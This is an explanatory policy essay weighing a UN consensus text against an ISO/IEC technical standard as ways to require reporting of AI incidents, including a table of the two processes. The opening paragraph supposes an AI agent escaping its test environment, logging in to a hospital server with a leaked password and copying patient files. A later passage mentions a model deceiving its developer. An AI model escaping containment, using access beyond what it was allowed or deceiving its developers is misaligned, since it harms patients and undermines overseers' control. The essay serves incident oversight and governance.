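Suppose an advisory body finds that governments learn about dangerous incidents too late. Several states then propose requiring developers to tell a regulator within 72 hours if their AI system enters a computer without permission. Two years later, an AI agent escapes from a company's test environment, uses a leaked password to log in to a hospital's server and copies some patient files. Staff notice and shut it down, and no patient is harmed.

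| Stage | UN consensus text | Technical standard |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A government must raise it, since the UN panel cannot recommend rules | A national standards body proposes a project |
| Drafting | Diplomats | Technical experts, including company employees |
| Approval | One determined state can block or weaken it | A large majority of participating countries can approve it |
| Legal force | None until states pass laws | None until laws or regulators adopt it |
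| Reporting | Companies tell governments, which tell the UN | Companies tell a regulator |

The UN text could stall before drafting begins, because the resolution that created the yearly dialogue does not list incidents among its subjects. If a government raised the rule in New York in May 2027, states with leading AI companies would probably want an exception for national security. The duty to report within 72 hours might become encouragement to share information where appropriate. Every state could endorse that wording without passing a law, and the company would still have no duty to report the hospital incident.

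Even if states passed laws, someone would still have to collect the reports. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) suggests that governments could gather data on AI risks and the UN could combine it, as the World Health Organization does for epidemics. This would cost the UN little, but a state that reported honestly would look more dangerous than one that reported nothing, so the system would need a binding duty to report.

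The main difficulty in writing a technical standard would be defining an incident. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, have a joint committee on AI in which each country has one member. No single country can veto a standard, but developing one often takes about three years. Developers' employees may also argue for counting only incidents that injure someone. Scholefield and colleagues report a suggestion that AI safety institutes write standards themselves, which would be faster but might seem less legitimate.

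The finished standard would be voluntary, but the EU and California already require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, which they define differently. Copying patient files might count in the EU as a breach of fundamental rights. In California, loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, so the hospital case might not qualify unless the model had also deceived its developer in a dangerous way. Regulators could use the standard to interpret these laws, but legislators would have to amend the laws to cover every unauthorised login. American federal agencies could also ignore the standard, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did with ICRP's lower limit for workers.

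The standard is more likely than a UN text to get the hospital case reported, because some regulators already have the power to demand reports. But a UN text could reach countries that have no AI regulator. Both need a clear definition of an incident. The UN panel could write one without breaking the ban on prescribing policy, since a definition does not require anyone to report.
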